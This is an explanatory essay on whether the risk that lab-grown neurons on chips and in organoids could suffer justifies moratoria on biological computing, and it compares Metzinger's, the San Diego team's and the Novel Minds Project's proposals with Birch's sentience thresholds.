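# Should a Risk of Suffering Halt Biological Computing? Precautionary Reasoning and the Case for Moratoria

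## Computers made of living neurons, and why suffering is in question

Biological computing uses living cells to process information. In its best-known form, neurons grow on a chip with electrodes. A conventional computer sends them small electrical pulses, and software reads their electrical activity as output. The neurons are often human, grown from stem cells. Experiments of this kind go back to the 1990s. The Australian company Cortical Labs now sells such machines, and in 2026 it unveiled small data centres built from them in Melbourne and, with partners, in Singapore.

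Neurons are also the cells that people and animals use to feel pain. Some writers and campaigners think even a small chance of creating something that suffers is too much, so they want a moratorium, which would suspend the work for a set time or until a stated condition is met. Others find the worry far-fetched for a thin layer of cells on a chip. Both views depend on what the machines are and what they do.

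### How the machines work

The neurons are grown from "a small bit of blood or skin", Brett Kagan, the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, explains in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. Technicians isolate certain cells from the sample, turn them back into stem cells and grow an indefinite supply of neurons from those, without removing any from a human brain. Scientists learned to turn cells back into stem cells about twenty years ago. Before that, researchers had to take human stem cells from embryos, according to Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*.

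*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, describes in detail how to grow neurons on a chip. The researchers turn stem cells into neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, or of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They freeze the young neurons after 30 or 40 days and later thaw them onto a chip with 60 electrodes, in some cultures over a bed of supporting cells called astrocytes. They then keep the chip at body temperature for 60 days while the neurons mature, adding fresh nutrients three times a week.

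A loop of stimulation and response turns this tissue into a computer. Zhou and colleagues write it as *y* = *d*(*b*(*e*(*x*))). An encoder *e* converts information *x* into pulses, the biological network *b* responds to them, and a decoder *d* converts the response into an output *y*. In their test, a simulated agent on a six-by-six grid had to find "food" by its smell. The encoder turned the direction of the smell into a pulse rate, from 4 pulses a second for a smell from the left, through 22 for one from straight ahead, to 40 for one from the right or behind. The decoder counted spikes, the neurons' electrical discharges, in three regions of the chip. The region that was most active relative to its usual level determined the agent's next move. The network then received feedback in the form of regular bursts of pulses after a helpful move and random pulses after any other.

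The encoder and decoder stayed fixed throughout each trial, so only the living tissue could change. With the best 1 per cent of settings, the share of correct moves rose from 39 to 53 per cent over five episodes, where guessing would give 33. Chips that held nutrient fluid but no cells stayed near 10 per cent. The team found the best settings by screening 1,296 combinations on 26 cultures, and ended with twelve that worked consistently. The controls make it hard to deny that the tissue learned something, though a short fixed rule could also solve the task.

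### Flat cultures, organoids and assembloids

The neurons in the Cortical Labs machines lie in a flat layer. A neural organoid is a three-dimensional tissue, grown from stem cells, that organises itself to resemble part of a brain. Researchers gather stem cells into a small sphere, embed it in a supporting gel and either leave it to develop or guide it with a timed mix of molecules. The month-old organoids that Undark describes are about a millimetre wide. Researchers can also join organoids that model different brain regions to form an assembloid. Annie Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University reported one in July 2025 that was about the size of a small blueberry, and Kathuria regards it as a rudimentary model of a fetal brain. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, insists that organoids "aren't brains", because they are too small and lack the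 right architecture.

Some groups compute with organoids as well. New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* reports that a team at the University of Bristol passed signals from a touch sensor through human forebrain organoids of around 10,000 cells. Software could then identify the Braille letter 61 per cent of the time from one organoid's response and 83 per cent from three. The headline overstates the result, since the organoids learned nothing and the software identified the letters.

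Mouse organoids at the University of California, Santa Cruz, whose activity controlled a cart balancing a simulated pole, improved with training. With corrective stimulation, they reached proficient control in 46 per cent of test cycles, more than ten times the rate without it. The gain vanished after about 45 minutes of rest, according to Jacobs in *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem*. The company FinalSpark rents out organoids over the internet, each on eight electrodes, and customers can expose them to dopamine and serotonin as a training signal, according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*.

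### From Pong to a server rack

Researchers had connected cultured neurons to simulated animals by 1997 and to robots by 2004, according to *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* (2025). The work drew public attention with DishBrain, a system that Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected to a version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and activity in other regions of the chip moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, all electrodes delivered the same brief pulse train, and when it missed, the neurons received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation. The design is based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, according to which self-organising systems tend to act in ways that make their input more predictable.

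During twenty-minute sessions, the rallies grew longer with both mouse and human neurons, but not with cell-free chips or when the cultures received no information about the ball. The improvement did not carry over reliably from one day to the next. Kagan and colleagues call the network "incredibly simple" compared with the brain of even a small animal. Press reports usually say DishBrain had 800,000 neurons, but in the paper that is the number of mouse cells on each chip. Chips made with the main human method received about a million cells.

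Cortical Labs introduced a commercial successor, the CL1, in March 2025. It is a self-contained box with pumps, filters and temperature control that keeps a culture alive for up to six months. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that FinalSpark's cultures last between two and twelve weeks. National Geographic gives the CL1's price as $35,000, and customers can also rent time on one over the internet. In early 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of a CL1 controlling a character in the shooting game Doom. The character died often, and the neurons worked in combination with a standard learning algorithm, though Scientific American reports that the combination did better than the algorithm alone.

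The data centres followed quickly. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) reported that the Melbourne facility was unveiled in March, and by August 120 units were running there, according to the French technology site Clubic. The Singapore installation is a single rack of 20 units at the National University of Singapore's medical school. The partners showed it to about 80 guests on 6 August 2026, and the data-centre operator DayOne (2026) announced the launch on 17 August. DayOne lists drug discovery and research on neurological disease among the aims, and the founder of Cortical Labs adds robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection. Computer Weekly's *Neurons over silicon* reported that if the prototype succeeds, the partners intend to move into a commercial data centre and may expand in phases to as many as 1,000 units. Bloomberg judged that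 the technology was years or decades from competing with mainstream chips.

Published neuron counts for these machines differ. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), a study by outside users, puts a CL1 culture at about 800,000 neurons. Zhou and colleagues, who made their own cultures, seeded 200,000 in those that combined cortical and hippocampal cells. Both figures could be right, since Scientific American reports that 200,000 neurons ran the Doom demonstration and that a unit can house about 800,000. The lower figure is better supported as the number a chip has actually held, although it counts cells at seeding and some may die later.

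The best evidence on electricity use again comes from Zhou and colleagues, who logged 67 units for two days and found a median draw of 22.7 watts. That fits Cortical Labs' figures of about 25 watts per unit and 800 to 1,000 watts for a full rack, reported in Stan (2026), *A data centre rack running on living neurons*. Clubic gives 850 to 1,000 watts per unit, apparently mistaking the figure for a full rack for that of a single unit. These numbers don't show whether the machines save energy, because Cortical Labs has not published consumption per task.

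iDNES.cz's *Firma staví datacentra z živých lidských mozkových buněk. Teoreticky mají spoustu výhod* compares one CL1 with a small mining bee, which has about 234,000 neurons, and with a human brain, which has 86 billion. A thousand units with 200,000 neurons each would hold 200 million, but in a thousand separate bee-sized networks, because each unit encloses its own culture. The bee comparison is also limited because a bee's neurons form an organised brain inside a body, while the neurons on a chip form a sheet.

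### Two meanings of "sentient"

The word "sentience" in the title of the DishBrain paper did much to bring suffering into the discussion. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. This is a modest definition, and a thermostat that adjusted its own settings from experience would come close to meeting it. The data support the claim in this sense, since the cultures received signals and changed their activity in response.

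Most readers took the word differently. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, thirty neuroscientists (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) described a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". When the DishBrain paper was published, the Science Media Centre (2022) circulated an expert comment that called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". Uppsala University's Ethics Blog attributed the controversy to a technical term that looks like an everyday one. The confusion has continued. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) cites the DishBrain result as showing a basic form of sentience in organoids, although DishBrain was a flat culture and its makers meant responsiveness.

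In ethics the vocabulary runs as follows. *Consciousness* is having any subjective experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be the creature in question. *Valence* is the quality that makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences with valence, such as pleasure and pain. A being that perceived colours and shapes but never minded anything would be conscious without being sentient. A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe it something. Many philosophers hold that sentience is enough for moral status, because a being that can suffer can be wronged by being made to. Usage varies even among specialists: *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* notes that some writers count plants as sentient because they respond to stimuli, while others require positive and negative experiences.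 Only sentience in the ethical sense bears on a *suffering risk*, the chance that an activity creates a being that suffers, at any scale. (The related term "s-risk" usually refers to suffering on an astronomical scale.)

The DishBrain experiments did not test for that kind of sentience, but the random stimulation that followed a miss raises the question. Scientific American describes chaos as the punishment in this training method and order as the reward. If a culture changes its activity in ways that make the random stimulation rarer, perhaps the stimulation is unpleasant. Kagan rejects this inference and compares it to asking whether a computer likes the reward function in a machine-learning program. Kagan has a commercial interest in that answer, but the reasoning is sound, because a system can adjust to avoid a signal without feeling anything, as much ordinary software does. One result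 in the DishBrain paper also counts against the noise being painful. When the team replaced it with a few seconds of silence, the cultures still outperformed those that got no feedback, though by less than with the noise. Avoidance alone is weak evidence of feeling in the tissue, although none of this rules it out.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Disputes about these machines often run together three things that people do not know.

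Some of the uncertainty is about facts that better experiments can settle, such as how many neurons survive on a chip, how they connect, and whether anything they learn lasts. The answers can change quickly, as they have for memory. The DishBrain cultures seemed to start afresh each day. More recently, Al Bayan's *خلايا دماغية للإيجار.. هل تستأجر الشركات عقلك مستقبلاً؟*, which draws on reporting in *Nature*, described unpublished experiments from the University of Nebraska in which CL1 cultures could still play the racing game Mario Kart after training on other tasks. The researchers used reservoir computing, a method in which ordinary software typically learns to interpret a network's responses, so part of the retained skill may lie in the software.

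Uncertainty about theories of consciousness is harder to reduce. Two scientists could agree on every measurement of a culture and still disagree about whether it feels anything, because they hold different views of what produces experience. According to Talavera and Ulmann, integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system integrates information, is the only widely recognised theory under which present organoids would be conscious to some degree. Critics think the theory is flawed because it implies that such systems are conscious. Other researchers hold that today's organoids are too simple to be conscious, or that consciousness cannot arise without a body. More data from the same chip will not settle which view is right, though scientists have proposed tests and markers that might help.

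There is also uncertainty about values, which would remain even if the science were complete. Suppose everyone agreed that a culture had a one in a million chance of feeling something faintly unpleasant for a few seconds. People would still disagree about how much such a slight experience matters, whether it matters more because the cells are human, and how much medical research it would be right to give up to prevent it.

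A proposal to halt biological computing has to deal with all three at once. Nobody has shown that a CL1 culture can suffer, but nobody can rule it out completely, so the proposal also has to address whether a nonzero risk is enough to stop the work.

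## What the moratorium proposals would stop, and their arguments

Several writers want to stop some or all of this work without waiting for proof of suffering, but they disagree about which part to stop. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would halt work on artificial consciousness. A proposal from a group of neuroscientists in San Diego concerned organoids. The Novel Minds Project, a small advocacy effort, would stop commercial data centres but let laboratories carry on. To judge a proposal, a reader needs to know which activity it would stop, what would bring the restriction into force, how long it would last, what would end it, and the main premise behind it. Press reports have got some of these details wrong.

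### Metzinger's ban until 2050

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. The argument has four premises and a conclusion in two parts:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines could increase it dramatically and irrevocably.
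3. Nobody can calculate this risk at present, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to every kind of hardware.
4. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of that magnitude.
5. Therefore the research should stop until 2050, and society should meanwhile pay for work that reduces the ignorance.

Two moral views support the first premise. Metzinger holds that all and only sentient beings have moral standing, and that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Many people who reject the second view could still accept the premise, because it allows exceptions for very good reasons. But Metzinger doesn't specify which reasons are good enough. The makers of biological computers would cite drug discovery and research on brain disease, and a regulator couldn't decide from the premise alone whether to accept those reasons.

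Metzinger (2013) made an earlier version of the argument in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* by imagining an ethics committee that receives an application to breed infants with cognitive disabilities for urgent scientific purposes. Any decent committee would refuse. Metzinger predicts that the first conscious machines would resemble those infants, with poor senses, clumsy movement and many negative emotions, because early engineering is full of errors. The comparison is effective because nobody doubts that infants have experiences. Whether a machine or a cell culture has them is in doubt, so the example shows how bad the outcome would be but not how likely it is.

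The second premise is about scale. Metzinger writes that conscious machines might one day far outnumber humans, especially if they include virtual agents, and that the few million people who shape the technology would be responsible for all of them. This premise doesn't apply well to living neurons, because technicians have to grow each culture afresh and it dies within months, while anyone can copy software almost for free. Biological computing could still cause a great deal of suffering if the industry grew large, but it couldn't expand as quickly as software.

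The third premise also changes when the hardware is alive. Metzinger wants a theory of suffering that covers all hardware because machines may be very unlike brains, but he accepts that scientists can already extrapolate from humans to many other animals. Neurons on a chip are closer to those animals than silicon is, at least in material, so scientists have a stronger basis for extrapolating to them. The risk is therefore easier to study but also harder to dismiss.

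The ban could end early or continue past 2050, depending on what the research found. Metzinger gives no argument for choosing that year, and the paper's last line offers an alternative end point, "until we know what we are doing". He also admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be what first produces it. A regulator would therefore have to distinguish research that studies suffering from research that risks causing it. As a first step, Metzinger lists four conditions that he thinks any suffering system must meet, so that engineers could prevent suffering by blocking one of them.

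It is less clear who would enforce the ban. Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020 and reports that the group deliberately cut artificial suffering and other long-term risks from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists saw these topics as a threat to their marketing. He concludes that scientists can't rely on political institutions and have to find a solution themselves. Without governments, a global ban would depend on researchers restraining one another.

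The ban proposed in *Artificial Suffering* would leave most AI research alone, but the introduction to Metzinger's *Why we should worry about computer suffering*, an article on IAI News, describes the demand as a ban on all AI research. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, agree that people might create large numbers of conscious systems and cause them to suffer, but they respond more mildly, by proposing principles for doing the research responsibly.

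### Whether neurons on a chip are "post-biotic"

Metzinger's ban applies to consciousness in "post-biotic" systems. He explained in 2013 that the term covers systems for which the distinction between artificial and natural "makes little sense". It therefore doesn't cover only machines without biological parts, as the word suggests, which would exclude a CL1. One of the examples is artificial control running on a fully biological substrate, or human-made software on naturally evolved hardware. This closely resembles a CL1, which has a software encoder and decoder on either side of living cells.

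Some passages in the 2021 paper suggest otherwise. Metzinger describes the field as designing conscious systems "on artificial hardware", worries about suffering spilling over from biology into AI, and once lists biological, artificial and post-biotic systems separately. The 2013 definition still seems the better guide, because the later paper summarises points from the earlier one and concludes that biological properties make no difference to whether a suffering being counts. On this reading, a CL1 is post-biotic. An organoid grown to study a disease, with no electrodes or software, is harder to classify.

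The ban covers work on a post-biotic system only if the work aims at consciousness or knowingly risks it. Cortical Labs presents its machines as computers and research tools, and Kagan has called consciousness in them very unlikely. Whether the company "knowingly risks" consciousness depends on what the phrase means. Metzinger does not say whether a developer must believe that the chance is substantial or only be aware that it isn't zero. The first reading would cover hardly anyone in the field today, while the second would cover almost everyone working with cultured neurons, including people who study epilepsy. For biological computing, the choice between them matters more than the definition of "post-biotic".

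### Krzanowski's charge of a category error

Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, argues that Metzinger's case is unsound because it makes a category error. A category error is attributing to something a property that only things of another kind can have, as in "the number two is blue". Krzanowski finds two claims in Metzinger's argument and accepts the first, that humans and other conscious animals suffer. The second is that consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so conscious machines would be conscious exactly as living things are, with the same capacity to suffer. Krzanowski calls this assumption "cognitive equivalence" and thinks it wrongly transfers properties twice, first from real organisms to imaginary machines and then from those to real machines that engineers might build later.

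Metzinger does not make the second claim. He writes that *some* conscious machines will be able to suffer. He calls his four conditions necessary but explicitly does not call them sufficient, and he sketches designs for conscious machines that could not suffer. He also thinks machine suffering, if it occurred, might be nothing like ours. Krzanowski concedes part of this at one point, noting that nobody knows whether synthetic systems would suffer and that Metzinger claims only that the possibility can't be excluded.

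The charge would be weak even if Metzinger did assume equivalence. "The number two is blue" is nonsense, but Krzanowski grants that the idea of a suffering machine involves no logical contradiction. A coherent claim with little evidence behind it is a conjecture, and Krzanowski also uses that word for it. People can reason about things that don't exist yet, as engineers do when they estimate the chance that an unbuilt bridge would collapse.

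Engineers can do that because they have seen many other bridges, but nobody has seen a conscious machine. Krzanowski is right that this is a problem, because a global ban is a lot to ask for on the strength of a possibility, and Metzinger says little about how probable the harm is. Krzanowski adds that similar uncertainty surrounds most advanced AI research and that "nobody calls to stop this work". That was already untrue in 2024, since the Future of Life Institute had published a widely signed letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Krzanowski also objects in a note, without elaborating, that a ban might drive the research underground or into the military, and that the same reasoning would imply that people should stop having children.

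The charge of a category mistake hardly applies to biological computing. Krzanowski defines an artefact as a non-biological thing and accepts that biological systems suffer once they reach a certain level of organisation. Neurons on a chip are biological, so a critic who followed Krzanowski's reasoning would have to argue that a culture falls below that level, which is a question about evidence.

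### The 2019 call to halt organoid research

Two years before Metzinger's paper, a team from the Green Neuroscience Laboratory in San Diego, run by Elan Ohayon and Ann Lam, told the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience that organoid research was "perilously close to crossing this ethical Rubicon and may have already done so". According to ScienceAlert, which quotes the team's abstract, they argued that organoids resemble natural brain tissue by design and already match the structure and activity of sentient brains "in critical domains". They concluded that organoids might be capable of sentient activity and saw an urgent need for criteria to define sentience.

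Some experiments from that year help explain the alarm. One organoid, roughly as complex as a fetal brain at 12 to 13 weeks, connected itself to a nearby piece of spinal cord and muscle. In other organoids, researchers recorded electrical activity that looked like human brain waves. These findings make it harder to dismiss the possibility of sentience, but they don't show that organoids match sentient brains in the critical respects. Showing that would require knowing which respects are critical, and the team was asking scientists to work that out.

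Other researchers were less worried about existing organoids. Greely told The Scientist that scientists do not think organoids are likely to feel pain, partly because the tissue is not complex enough. Christof Koch, then chief scientist of the Allen Brain Institute in Seattle, was more concerned about where the research was heading. He warned in Upworthy Science's *Biologists are Growing Mini-Brains. What If They Become Conscious?* that the closer the organoid researcher Alysson Muotri came to his goals, the more likely someone was to grow a brain capable of pain and distress.

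Accounts differ on what the San Diego team wanted to stop. The Swaddle reported a call to halt all brain organoid research, and its funding, until scientists had established checks and balances. Upworthy Science described a partial moratorium. The partial version fits better with Ohayon's comment to The Guardian, repeated by ScienceAlert, that nobody should do research in which something might suffer. That principle would allow research on organoids that clearly could not suffer. But without agreed criteria for identifying them, a partial moratorium might stop nearly as much research as a complete one.

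A complete halt would have stopped useful research. Organoids had already helped researchers study autism, schizophrenia and birth defects caused by the Zika virus, as The Swaddle notes, and scientists were promoting them as a replacement for some animal experiments. Ohayon and Lam's laboratory also rejects animal experiments, so its position is consistent. Someone who accepts animal research would have to consider whether stopping organoid work might send some scientists back to mice, which can certainly suffer.

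The team was addressing laboratory research on organoids, three years before DishBrain played Pong. The call would plausibly cover the organoids that FinalSpark rents out and those used to read Braille in Bristol. It does not clearly cover the flat cultures in a CL1, which lack the three-dimensional structure that worried the team.

### The Novel Minds Project and "brain farming"

The proposals aimed most directly at biological computing come from the Novel Minds Project, which began publishing under a pseudonym on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. It wants to prevent what it calls "brain farming", the commercial use of new forms of consciousness for computing. In September 2025 it proposed a global ban on commercialising biological computing, including for military and consumer purposes, that would still allow regulated research. The author was highly confident that someone should act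 to prevent a brain farming industry, but much less certain that a ban was the right way to do so.

In March 2026, after the announcement of the data centres in Melbourne and Singapore, the project published *Brain Farming is No Longer Hypothetical*, calling for "an immediate moratorium on the use of biological neural tissue as commercial computing infrastructure". The post gives no end date and no explicit condition for lifting the moratorium. The author objects to commercialisation "before adequate safeguards" exist, and told a commenter that a halt would give people time to discuss and introduce other policies. This implies that the moratorium would end once a working system of regulation exists, but the post doesn't specify what that system would have to contain.

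The project made its main case in 2025, with three arguments. The first is that human brain cells are known to support conscious experience. For silicon, the possibility rests on theory alone, so the author considers biological computing the only form of computing with direct evidence of the risk. However, the evidence comes from whole brains in living bodies. It is a reason to worry more about neurons than about silicon, but it doesn't show that 200,000 neurons in a sheet have any experience. It also has little to do with the cells being human, because mouse neurons support experience in mice.

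The second argument is that preventing an industry is easier than reforming one, as the project illustrates with factory farming. There is widespread evidence that farm animals suffer, and many people care about it, yet campaigners have to fight producers, lobbyists and settled habits for every improvement. Competition makes reform harder because a company that spends money on welfare can lose out to one that doesn't. One of the project's posts quotes Kagan's point that people already test on animals and eat them with little worry, and its author fears that society will treat new kinds of minds the same way.

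The analogy with animal farming helps explain the politics, but it isn't evidence that cultured neurons are sentient. Farm animals clearly are, and the dispute is over what people owe them. Because the sentience of cultured neurons is in doubt, a growing industry might harm no one. The analogy is most useful as a warning that the people who later judge the evidence may have money at stake. *Brain Farming is No Longer Hypothetical* argues that every dollar invested depends on the assumption that these systems don't matter morally, and that this assumption will come under pressure just when it is most expensive to give up.

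So far the industry is small. A full Singapore installation of 1,000 CL1 units would cost about $35 million at the list price, while DayOne was hoping for a $20 billion valuation in its public share sale, according to the March post. DayOne could therefore abandon the project with little loss, but Cortical Labs could not, because its business depends on these machines. The post also attributes both data centres to DayOne, whereas Bloomberg reported that the Melbourne one belongs to Cortical Labs and that DayOne is its partner in Singapore. This matters for the campaign because the post's author wants to brief DayOne's investors and the banks handling its share sale, which would put little direct pressure on the Melbourne centre if Cortical Labs owns it.

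The project's third argument is that a ban would set a precedent, because the coalitions and laws created for it could later protect conscious software. Whether they could depends on the legal rationale for the ban. A law against exploiting systems that might be conscious could extend to software, but a law against misusing human tissue would not, and might strengthen the idea that only living tissue deserves protection. The author acknowledges this danger and asks campaigners to talk about potentially conscious systems rather than human cells. But the author also relies partly on public disgust at the use of human cells, which conflicts with that request.

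The project also answered three objections:

- *The campaign distracts from digital minds, which may matter more.* The author replies that nobody knows whether digital consciousness is possible. If experience requires living tissue, biological computing could be the main source of new minds.
- *Biological computers could make AI safer,* for instance because people can shut them down easily or because they might share human values. The author doubts that this will matter at the speed AI is advancing, and thinks regulated research could deliver any real insights without commercial sales.
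- *A global ban is unlikely and nobody could enforce it.* The author points to international coordination on human experimentation and on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and says that a ban faces no organised opposition.

The last reply is the least convincing. The United States paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research between 2014 and 2017, but there has never been a worldwide ban. Whatever was true in 2025, the March 2026 post itself describes well-funded companies with strong incentives to play down the risks.

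One reader of *Brain Farming is No Longer Hypothetical* asked why neurons were worse than the ordinary data centres that run AI. The author answered that sentience only has to be *more likely* in neurons than in silicon. That explains why someone might start with neurons, but it doesn't show whether the risk is high enough to stop anything. Another reader expected some countries to allow biological data centres whatever others did, and preferred a tax on biological computing to fund research into its ethics. The author replied that a halt should come first because no regulator is in place to run such alternatives, but the same objection applies to a moratorium, which also needs a regulator.

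The project's author does not believe that today's machines are sentience candidates, the philosopher Jonathan Birch's term for systems that may not be sentient but are so on at least one reasonable, evidence-based theory. In 2025 the author also wrote that current systems probably lack moral value. The argument for stopping a CL1 data centre now is therefore about future systems, not possible suffering in the neurons it contains. The author argues that commercial pressure will produce larger and more capable systems, and that nobody will be able to stop them once enough money is at stake. A critic can accept everything the project says about present devices and still reject the moratorium by arguing that regulators could step in later.

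The boundary between research and commerce is also less clear than the proposal requires. The Singapore prototype is in a university research institute, and NUS Medicine, the university's medical school, describes itself as a partner of the two companies. The prototype is both a university project and a trial run for a commercial product. The March post would allow only research "without ties to widespread commercialization", which seems to rule the prototype out. Read strictly, that wording might also rule out a hospital scientist who rents time on a CL1 to test an epilepsy drug, because the rent supports the company.

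### The proposals compared

All four versions would take effect immediately, whereas a conditional moratorium that Birch has suggested would begin only after a warning sign appeared in the tissue.

| | Metzinger (2021) | Ohayon and colleagues (2019) | Novel Minds Project (2025) | Novel Minds Project (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Research that aims at or knowingly risks artificial consciousness | Organoid research with a potential for suffering; all organoid research in some reports | Commercial, military and consumer use of biological computing | Neural tissue as commercial computing infrastructure |
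| **Trigger** | Present ignorance about consciousness and suffering | Organoids' growing resemblance to sentient brains | The first commercial products | Plans for data centres |
| **Duration** | Until 2050, or shorter or longer if research justifies it | Open | Indefinite | Open |
| **Exit condition** | Enough understanding of consciousness and suffering | Criteria for sentience and ethical rules | None stated | Safeguards and regulation, by implication |
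| **Main premise** | Nobody should run an incalculable risk of vast suffering | Organoids may already be sentient | Human neurons can support experience, and prevention is easier than reform | Investment will make it too costly to admit that later systems matter |
| **Effect on a CL1 data centre** | Depends on the meaning of "knowingly risks" | Unclear, because the cultures are flat | Stops it | Stops it, unless it counts as research |

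## Deciding whether the risk is credible enough to count

A rule against any activity with a nonzero chance of causing suffering would forbid almost everything, because nearly any object might have experiences according to some theory of consciousness. For example, the strong form of integrated information theory implies that any system whose parts are causally integrated has some kind of experience, while the weak form is only about which part of the human brain supports consciousness. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, points out that the strong form would include organoids that model kidneys, guts and hearts. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, note that the theory even allows for consciousness in a photodiode, a simple light sensor. They also discuss panpsychism, the view that the smallest physical things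 are conscious.

A regulator who acted on every such theory would have to halt kidney research and the manufacture of light sensors. The rule would not help anyone choose between alternatives either, since a scientist who replaced organoids with mice would be swapping a small chance of causing suffering for a near certainty. The rule gets some of its appeal from the ambiguity of the word "possible". The claim that neurons on a chip could possibly suffer may mean only that nobody has ruled it out, or that there is some evidence for it. It is easy to establish the first and then act as if one had established the second.

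Birch instead proposes an old standard called moral certainty, which means having enough confidence, even without proof, to set a possibility aside when grave practical questions are at stake. Some consequentialists would object that a tiny probability still matters if the harm is large enough. But many improbable theories have conflicting implications, and Birch thinks policy discussions would break down if they had to accommodate them all.

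Counting neurons doesn't give a better threshold, because what matters is how they are organised. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet there is no evidence that it generates conscious experience, and people born without one can think more or less normally. A system with few neurons might also be sentient. Birch considers bees sentience candidates, although they have only about a million neurons. Most of the proposed thresholds try to capture how neurons are organised.

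### Comparing organoids with fetuses

Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, draw the line at the onset of consciousness, because an organoid can't suffer before then. They estimate when that happens by extrapolating from human fetuses. Some researchers estimate that consciousness begins at around 25 weeks of gestation and the perception of pain at around 30, but Koplin and Savulescu think nobody can rule out consciousness at 20. Until an organoid resembles the brain of a 20-week fetus, they argue, the ordinary rules for stem cell research are enough. After that, scientists should treat it as possibly conscious and take its interests into account. They could still experiment on it for a good enough reason, as they do on mice.

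This threshold is difficult to apply because an organoid can resemble a fetal brain in one respect and not in others. Koplin and Savulescu mean a resemblance in structure, and organoids are still far from the structure of a whole brain at 20 weeks. But their cells mature much faster. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) reports that after two and a half months, cortical neurons in organoids resemble those of a fetus 19 to 24 weeks after conception. Undark reports that organoids grown for more than nine months show some features of brain cells after birth. An organoid that models only the cortex might one day closely match a 20-week cortex while lacking every other part of the brain, and it is unclear whether such an organoid would meet the threshold.

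Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, are not confident about the 20-week figure even for fetuses. They cite Derbyshire and Bockmann's suggestion that fetuses should, as a precaution, be treated as potentially sentient from 12 weeks. That is when the first known connections appear from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the subplate, a layer beneath the developing cortex. The 2019 organoid comparable to a 12- to 13-week fetal brain would be well below a 20-week threshold but right at a 12-week one.

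Birch and Browning don't want to use the 12-week line for organoids. Scientists can't experiment freely on human fetuses, so their estimates of when fetal sentience begins are very uncertain, and an organoid policy based on those estimates would be just as uncertain. Birch and Browning would rather look for signs of sentience in organoids directly and use the findings to improve policy on fetuses.

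### Any serious and credible theory

Birch and Browning propose that researchers take proportionate precautions if an organoid contains structures or mechanisms that are sufficient for conscious experience according to at least one serious and credible theory. This threshold is deliberately low. They would count the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory that the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, can produce experience without any cortex, although they admit that it has few supporters and fairly weak evidence.

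In practice they would watch for a recognisable midbrain, thalamus or cortical subplate. The subplate and thalamus are also the basis of the 12-week estimate, so fetal development still influences their list. The larger difficulty is deciding which theories are serious and credible. A supporter of strong integrated information theory would say the theory qualifies, and counting it would make the threshold almost as low as "nonzero".

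Birch later dealt with this by listing five positions that he thinks everyone should treat as realistic, whichever one they favour. They run from the most restrictive to the most inclusive:

- R1: sentience requires brain mechanisms that only primates have.
- R2: it requires mechanisms of the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that only mammals have.
- R3: mammals need a neocortex for it, but other animals can achieve it with structures that do a similar job, such as part of the bird brain.
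- R4: even mammals don't need a neocortex, because the midbrain and nearby structures can support a minimal form. Animals without backbones are not sentient.
- R5: as R4, except that other brain structures can do the midbrain's job, as perhaps in insects.

Views outside this range do not count for practical purposes. Birch excludes the view that sentience requires language, because people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often vividly describe what they experienced while they were without it. At the other end, he excludes the view that a spinal cord can feel on its own, as well as strong integrated information theory, which he considers speculative and unsupported by evidence.

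Birch proposes the range as a "meta-consensus", meaning that people who disagree about which answer is right could still agree on which answers are reasonable. He has not shown that scientists accept it, and supporters of strong integrated information theory would presumably reject it. Still, a regulator can use it to check a claim that a device might suffer, by asking which theory supports the claim and whether evidence from brains supports that theory.

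### Sentience candidates and the brainstem rule

Birch bases his notion of a sentience candidate on this range. A system is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the system, and if that evidence is rich enough for people to identify what might harm the system and design precautions. Birch acknowledges that whether ignoring a possibility is irresponsible is partly a value judgement. Candidature also doesn't settle what to do, because the precautions still have to be proportionate.

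Birch proposes a "brainstem rule" for organoids. An organoid of any size is a sentience candidate if it develops or is connected to a functioning brainstem that regulates its arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. The brainstem must include the midbrain, and an artificial substitute for the brainstem also counts if it does the same job.

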